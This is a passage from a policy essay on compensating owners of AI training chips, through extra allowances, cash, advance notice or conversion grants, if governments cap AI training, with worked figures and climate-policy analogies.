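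A conditional grant seems to suit the company with the training-only site. The government could pay part of the cost of converting the site to inference, and pay nothing if the company left it idle. An allowance would instead reward the company for keeping the site as it was.

### Who would pay for each kind of relief?

| Relief | What owners get | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary larger share | Extra allowances for some years | Other countries and companies, which get fewer |
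| Compensation | Money for some or all of the loss | Taxpayers, or buyers of allowances if auctions fund it |
| Notice or a phase-in | More time to train | Everyone whom the extra training puts at risk |
| Help with adjustment | Grants to convert sites and retrain staff | Taxpayers |
| None | Nothing | Shareholders and lenders, and perhaps workers |

Giving one country a larger share, even temporarily, leaves less training for the others. In the ten-year example where the weight on holdings halves every year, the United States gets 206 units of training, compared with 40 under equal shares. The extra 166 units come from other countries, which owe American companies nothing for Washington's encouragement. If Washington misled its companies, it could compensate them with its own money or part of its own allowance.

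Money can compensate the company as well as a free allowance can. If states auctioned the allowance in the earlier example and gave the company the $1.2 billion, it would be just as well off over the four years. States could also stop the payments when the chips wore out, and could match them to each company's loss, for which chip holdings are a poor measure.

Kaplow notes that compensation requires an assessment of each company's loss, while grandfathering and delay don't, although officials still have to decide which assets qualify. Loss assessments for a training cap would be contentious because a company could make its loss look bigger by being slow to find customers. Basing payments on what a typical chip of the same age could earn from inference would avoid rewarding this, but would underpay a company whose site is unusually hard to adapt.

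A government might also subtract what the company owes to others. Lazou suggests that oil companies' claims for wasted investment may be small compared with what they should pay for the harm they have done. Likewise, an AI company may have a good claim for a useless building but still owe money for damage that its agents caused.

Notice costs the government nothing and can be worth a lot to owners. If states announced the cap a year early, the company in the example would lose three years of income instead of four, cutting its loss from $8 billion to $6 billion. But the world's compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, and every lab would have a reason to start its biggest training run before the deadline. Three months' notice would let most labs finish the runs they had already begun. If the danger were great enough to justify stopping those runs too, the labs would have a stronger case for money.

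States can give a different kind of notice without allowing any extra training. They could announce today that chips bought from tomorrow will not entitle their owners to compensation or a larger share when a cap comes. Buyers would then have the incentive to prepare that Kaplow describes, and owners of older chips could still argue for either remedy.

Giving chip owners no relief would be hard on some people, but it would be less unusual than the owners might suggest. Those who bought H100s to rent out at $8 an hour saw the rent fall by three-quarters in little more than a year, and few people thought the government should make up the difference. The cap in the example reduces income per chip by a fifth. Owners who want help with this smaller loss need to explain why its cause matters so much. Their best explanation is probably that a government encouraged them to invest and then changed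 its mind. That would apply to some purchases and some governments, and it would support repaying part of what those buyers spent.

Once states announce a cap, other people will start to rely on it. Lazou imagines that an American president leads a developing country to believe the United States will do nothing about climate change, so the country spends heavily on sea walls that it turns out not to need. He thinks the country could ask the United States for compensation. Investors in clean energy could complain in the same way if governments promised to cut emissions and didn't. A Malaysian company might build a data center just for inference because governments had said that little training would be allowed anywhere. If those governments later gave incumbents generous extra allowances, the company would have planned for a cap that was never really imposed, and it would have a claim too.
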